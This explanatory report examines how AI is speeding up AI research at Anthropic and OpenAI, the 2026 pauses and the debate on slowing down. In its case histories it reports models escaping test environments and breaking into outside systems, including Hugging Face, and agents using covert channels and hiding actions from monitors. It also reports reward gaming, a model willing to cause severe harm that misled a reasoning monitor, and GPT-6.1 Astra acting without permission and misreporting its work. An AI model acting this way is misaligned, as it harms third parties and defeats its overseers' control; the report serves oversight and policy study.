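This could be why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR says the gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. METR says it could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

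### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence.

McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious reason not to publish the full version, but a regulator or a second group of auditors could still read it in confidence.

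METR published the index results, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's finding that no shortage of ideas, compute or data seems likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. Readers are therefore much less able to judge that finding than the index. METR lacks confidence in the finding and says its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding matters because whether the acceleration continues depends heavily on those bottlenecks, as the growth models show.

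The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public sentence may have been true, but omitting the estimate mattered because a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean something like 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

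### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast. A share of 50% would allow a doubling and 90% a tenfold speed-up, so a given increase in the share adds far more speed when the share is already high. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which is how Anthropic could double its pace while Claude led about a quarter of the work.

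Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of self-rated data is weak evidence for this forecast. If Claude has taken over the easiest work first, as in the apple-picking model, the remaining work will be harder to automate.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete those that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI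 researcher by March 2028.

The intern is a milestone in what AI can do, while METR measured how fast a company's models improve. OpenAI could have a capable intern and still improve its models at the old pace if experiments or human decisions limited progress.

### Thresholds and what companies must do when they reach them

Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". METR's main estimate is almost exactly at that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. In a November filing, Anthropic said that it may soon cross it.

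Whether 1.9 counts as 2 is the smallest problem in deciding if the threshold has been met. If the threshold applies to all progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of it. If it applies only to the part due to AI, the central figure is about 1.7, or less if Tadepalli is right. The answer could also depend on the choice of baseline. A company that assesses itself can resolve all these questions in its own favour without saying anything false.

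In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also checked the August Risk Report against an earlier warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's duties come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports containing its evidence, safeguards and analysis of the dangers. It has also promised to "work towards a practice of" getting public outside reviews of these reports. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like every company to be required to do.

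These duties mostly require Anthropic to explain itself. The new version of the policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so crossing the line does not by itself trigger a pause. McCandlish said on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, where it stands under the policy, and new steps on safety and security.

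OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and this level requires stronger security. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

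A company progressing twice as fast as before would thus meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's rule is stricter once a company reaches its threshold, but by then the company would be making five years of progress in one year, and people would have much less time to carry out a halt.

Thresholds based on measured progress also tend to give a late warning, because a change in the trend takes months to appear. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

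## Case histories: pausing research and resuming it

A threshold protects people only if a company that reaches it can stop, and starts again only for good reasons. Biologists stopped some of their research in 1974 and resumed it under agreed conditions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work on AI more than once.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg put off the experiment after other scientists worried that the altered bacteria could escape and infect people.

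In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. Berg's group had no power to enforce the moratorium, but nobody is known to have broken it.

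About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with conditions. They ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched the precautions to the rank. The safest experiments needed only good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed restricted rooms with controlled airflow, and often bacteria so weak that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

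In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these conditions into rules for the scientists it funded. Some experiments required bacteria so weak that no more than one in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. The expected harms did not appear, and the NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s.

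A research field can stop, set conditions and continue, but this was easier for biologists than it would be for AI developers. Only a small number of laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories relied on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976, so there was hardly any industry yet. Scientists who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but they had no investors who stood to lose billions.

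The hazard was also easier to contain than it would be with AI. Biologists could use weakened bacteria because they were studying the DNA and didn't need the bacteria to be strong. An AI company couldn't weaken its models in the same way, because it sells their capabilities. An AI system might also look for ways to escape containment, which bacteria don't do.

Asilomar is weaker evidence for moratoriums than its reputation suggests. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether the precautions would have worked against a serious one. The scientists at Asilomar were also setting the rules for their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to this and delayed the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of ordinary residents reviewed them.

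### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big AI pause of 2026 followed actual harm. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that make its models refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out, broke into Hugging Face and took answers to the test from its database.

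Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public the week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

The prototype was never meant for release, so a rule that covered only products would not have prevented the attack. A useful pause had to include OpenAI's own research.

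### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let this work resume piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced these pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two weeks were over, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

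The Hugging Face break-in was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the break-in, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay to Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

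OpenAI set three kinds of requirement for its most capable models:

- Any code that a model writes has to run in an isolated environment, and a break-out from one environment should not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Automated detectors watch the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. If a top-priority alert comes in and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.
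- Researchers need stronger evidence, throughout training, that the model behaves as intended.

The monitoring takes a lot of compute, roughly a fifth as much as the work it monitors. The requirement for evidence of good behaviour is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for how much evidence is enough.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments four days later, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

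To see whether Astra would repeat the July attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differ, so both results can be right, but a company that relied only on its own test would have greatly underestimated the risk.

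### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

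Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar points out that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position in mid-August was that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It did pause particular activities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its use of the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model trains on, for several weeks.

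Before restarting training, Anthropic built a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to agree to check each environment for leaks, make sure the task was solvable, tell the model what was off limits, and watch it live. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until people had reviewed them.

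These conditions are mostly about containment, and the models' behaviour had improved less. When Anthropic recreated the worst of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The live blocking reliably caught such behaviour, but Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the original incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. This kind of shared flaw, where an AI checker makes the same mistake as the AI it checks, would undermine a chain of self-improving systems.

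Anthropic had also stopped some work earlier in the year because of warning signs in training. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects this prevented worse incidents, though it evidently did not prevent all of them. An agreement with METR for an independent investigation gives reviewers wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks.

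### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot through a configuration error. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, staff had half an hour to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the work, so either this alert ranked lower or staff took longer than the rule allowed.

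This time OpenAI stopped nearly all tool use by its most capable models, including in training and testing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second pause in three months. OpenAI announced the pause hours after saying it was investigating unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites over the summer, and some reports gave that as the reason for the pause. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said that it would resume once it was confident that more safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need further pauses.

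During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

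Attacking your own containment is a much better basis for restarting than a general feeling of confidence. However, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, so there may still be routes that are harder to exploit.

The public heard about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had described further weaknesses a day earlier, found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

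### The model that OpenAI held back

During that pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision was unrelated to the September escape, which involved a different model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to push past its limits.

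In this case, a company acted on a test result before the public had the model, at some disadvantage to itself. The setback was limited because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model in its own research.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review, with new processes such as safety cases, before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These checks are more structured than a promise to be careful, but they are all within OpenAI.

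### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said the delay would grow if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

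Anthropic also adopted the only measure in these cases that slows recursive self-improvement itself. After finishing a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help create later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait guarantees time for tests but not that the model will pass them, and two weeks is too short for the two-month tests in the growth example above.

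### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Fear of escaped bacteria | Leading scientists asked, others agreed | Two kinds of experiment | About 7 months | Precautions matched to danger | Partly, and more once the NIH had rules |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Some training and tool use | 2 weeks; largest run until 28 August | Isolation, monitoring, evidence of alignment | Partly: METR and Redwood studied the incident |
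| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, riskier training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Live blocking, isolation, rules for testers | Partly: METR got access to investigate the incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use of top models | 11 days | Repairs after agents attacked the containment | Barely: OpenAI announced the restart 3 weeks later |
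| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI | One release | No end date; GPT-6.2 came out 7 weeks later | Staying within permission, honest reports | No: OpenAI relied on internal tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Partly: METR evaluates its safety practices |

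AI companies in a race can stop, at least for short periods. Two of the leading developers gave up weeks of work on their most valuable projects, and OpenAI did so while its main rival said it did not need to pause its own best models. The pauses also led the developers to fix flaws, including some that nobody had known about.

But the summer pauses came only after models had broken into other people's systems, and every pause left some of the company's research running. Each company that wanted to resume also judged whether it was safe to do so. As far as anyone can tell, no company lost its lead by pausing, so these cases are poor evidence about a pause long enough to cause that, such as the year or more that is often optimal in Bostrom's model when the risk starts high.

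### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its reason, which Axios quoted in August, was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

This worry is reasonable because it follows from the incentives to race, but it is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against pausing in general. Berg's moratorium applied to every laboratory, so no scientist who complied fell behind the others. Anthropic itself says it would welcome a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

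A pledge matters most when there is strong pressure not to pause, for instance when a rival is close behind or shareholders want the next model. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. One could argue that the pledge was unnecessary because Anthropic paused some work in the summer and delayed a model in November without it, but Anthropic could have chosen otherwise both times without breaking its word.

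Even a company that keeps such a pledge would have to tell outsiders promptly when it stops and when it restarts. OpenAI took 22 days to announce its October restart. In the growth example with r = 2, the last two of the ten generations together take less than 20 days, so a company could finish both before anyone outside knew that training had resumed.

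## What researchers and the public say should come first

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself when it was safe to resume work. Researchers, company employees and the public have said what they think should happen before AI takes over AI research. They gave their views in interviews, a working group, open letters and polls.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in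 industry or at nonprofits.

Interviews like these can show what reasons researchers give, but not how common each view is in the field. People who agree to talk about automated AI research for up to an hour probably take it more seriously than those who ignore the invitation. The interviews also took place before the break-ins of 2026 and METR's measurements at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

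Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which 18 gave, was that it would make every other risk worse. Seventeen feared that regulators and other institutions would fall behind. But 16 participants also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 must have worried about automated research without being sure that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

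The biggest split was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher said people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Later evidence gives each side some support. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. However, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but chose badly between ideas, which many interviewees had expected to be the harder part.

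Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether these are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems:

- A precise line may measure the wrong thing. A system could pass a benchmark without being dangerous, or be dangerous without passing it. A vaguer line, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure at all.
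- Governments would have to check that companies comply, which one company researcher called "a nightmare".
- A line that comes too early forbids useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

The first problem has since appeared in practice. Anthropic set its threshold at two years of progress in one year, and whether it has crossed that threshold depends on which progress counts and which baseline is used. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is also a fair argument for red lines, because a company finds it harder to argue its way out of a simple rule.

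According to Field and colleagues, almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, but only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. The study is therefore better evidence that few researchers object to transparency than that researchers think it is enough. One participant suggested directly measuring how much AI helps researchers inside the companies, and METR did something close to this at Anthropic a year later.

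The exact numbers are less reliable than the reasons participants gave. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but their results section puts the figure at only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Field sorted the themes alone, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Field also used Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts.

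### The FAR.AI working group

Field and colleagues asked about risks and remedies in general, whereas Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 had to list specific, concrete and achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person assigned to the group refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but joined after the leader assured them that nobody had rigged the outcome. Over two sessions they listed many conditions in a spreadsheet, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once.

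Conitzer thinks the conditions ranged from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of alignment because members were picturing very different outcomes. He finds the less ambitious conditions unsatisfying. He would first like people to know how to think coherently about where recursive self-improvement would lead. It seems to him that even people passionate about automated alignment research do not feel ready for it today.

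This is one participant's report of a self-selected group at an event where attendees generally saw recursive self-improvement as a bad thing. A group keen to start it might have produced a much shorter list. Conitzer reports no vote, so it is unclear how many members supported each condition. But although the members broadly shared the same worry and their leader had asked them to be concrete, they did not settle on a few conditions. A larger and more varied group would probably find that even harder.

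### Two open letters

An open letter shows how many people were willing to sign a fixed text, but not what they would have written themselves or how many others saw it and declined.

The first of the two main letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dates from 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates. When the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Of these, 267 signed anonymously (copy of the list in akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By the next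 day, the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Superintelligence | "the frontier of automated AI development" |
| Request | A prohibition | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Development in the meantime | Stops | Continues |
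| Condition for going further | A broad consensus among scientists that developers will keep it safe and under control, and strong support from the public | None |
| When to slow down | Now | Left open |

Someone could consistently sign both the Statement and "Pacing the Frontier". The Statement sets conditions for proceeding but includes no way to enforce a prohibition. "Pacing the Frontier" concerns the means of slowing down and leaves open when to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes "Pacing the Frontier" as a request for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause.

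The Statement covers what companies might build rather than how they might build it, which is the subject of "Pacing the Frontier." In an intelligence explosion, a company could therefore automate nearly all of its research and still claim, until quite late, that it was not developing superintelligence. When the prohibition applies could also depend on how superintelligence is defined. The Statement's introduction describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most," a threshold that AI would reach sooner.

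Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says in that announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is true if developers can meet both conditions. But the Statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or which country's public must agree, so a government could keep the prohibition forever without breaking the Statement's terms.

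The people who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" want different things. Mowshowitz collects their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but calls it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Nate Soares of MIRI, who criticises the letter, points out that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness is deliberate and defends it, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures. That seems right, but the vagueness also means the number of signatures can't show how many employees want development to slow down.

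Mowshowitz quotes one count in which about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed the letter. The employee totals come from LinkedIn and probably include many people who do no research. Senior people signed at a higher rate, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter therefore had support from some company leaders as well as staff, and its mild wording may partly reflect what the companies could accept.

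In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies themselves to coordinate the pace of development while making progress on alignment and safety.

### Polls of the American public

Polls can reach people who would never attend a safety event or sign a letter. The most detailed one on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI. They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents were therefore considering something close to an intelligence explosion, and 64% thought that AI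 improving beyond human intervention was a good reason not to develop it.

Later polls used shorter questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second survey by the same firm, and Common Dreams reports one by Data for Progress about a bill in Congress. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) cover the pace of AI more generally. El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* also covers the Quinnipiac results.

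| Pollster and date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 64% said never, or only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe; 30% said never |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed it |
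| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% supported it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 (El Balad) | US adults | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% said stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
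| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Question wording accounts for some of the differences. The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a ban, so a respondent who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. Quinnipiac's first option was to stop until people can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. That is a much weaker condition than requiring proof of safety, because an evaluation could also show that a system is dangerous.

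In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States has to develop it faster than China. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of likely voters preferred safety measures to an outright ban or no rules. These results are consistent with majorities opposing superintelligence, since someone can want AI that finds new medicines without wanting AI that outdoes people at everything.

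Campaigners sometimes claim more than the polls support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, published the 2025 survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That group includes about 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and people who had no clear view.

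People can also answer questions like these without holding firm views. Among AI workers in the 2025 survey, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the 2025 survey, people most wanted scientific organisations and government regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and ranked the companies building it fourth, although the companies made the decisions in the pauses of 2026.

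### Conditions that recur and conditions that appear once

| Condition | Who wants it |
|---|---|
| Good evidence that the AI will be safe and controllable | The Statement's signatories, members of the FAR.AI group, most respondents in the 2025 survey |
| A way for companies or countries to slow down together | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the state lawmakers |
| Reports or standards that don't depend on a company's own word | Many of the interviewed researchers, most Americans |
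| Better security | Members of the FAR.AI group, signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Public consent | The Statement's signatories |
| Protection for workers | About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll, as a government priority |
| A guarantee that AI won't take over most of the universe with space probes | Members of the FAR.AI group |
| A clear idea of what the outcome could be | Conitzer |

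The sources in the first four rows do agree, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute was behind both the Statement and the 2025 survey, and many of the interviewees, company employees and FAR.AI attendees probably know one another. The agreement is also partly a matter of wording. A poll respondent who wants AI to be controllable may be satisfied with a reliable off switch, while a member of the FAR.AI group may mean a scientific understanding of alignment that nobody has yet. They could still disagree about every test that a regulator proposed.

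Public consent appears only once as a condition, although it is central to whether anyone is entitled to start an intelligence explosion. Many poll respondents care who decides, but requiring consent goes further because it would let the public refuse even if scientists agreed that the system was safe.

Conitzer's condition affects all the others, because people who consider only one outcome won't think of the precautions that another would require. For example, someone who expects an intelligence explosion to produce better hackers will ask for better cybersecurity, but probably won't suggest precautions involving space probes.

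## Rules for steering development and rules for prohibiting it

Rules for steering AI development and rules for prohibiting it both rely on conditions such as "good evidence that the AI is safe", but a prohibition stops development until those conditions are met. Such a condition has no effect unless someone is required to supply the evidence and someone else can act when it is missing.

### The measures Chan and colleagues propose

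*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of steering measures. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that if AI did all the research, the returns to research stayed at their historical level and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Passing a law can easily take longer than that, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

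They ask policymakers only to "consider" most of the measures and set no numerical limits. This may have made it easier for people from competing companies to sign the same text, but it leaves many hard choices open.

Embedded auditors would work inside a company and watch its research as it happens. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and to the office that supervises American national banks. Auditors would need to see a model before the company starts using it internally, because a research system can do a lot of work before any public release. They would also need to be allowed to report faults to someone outside the company, or they would only be acting as consultants.

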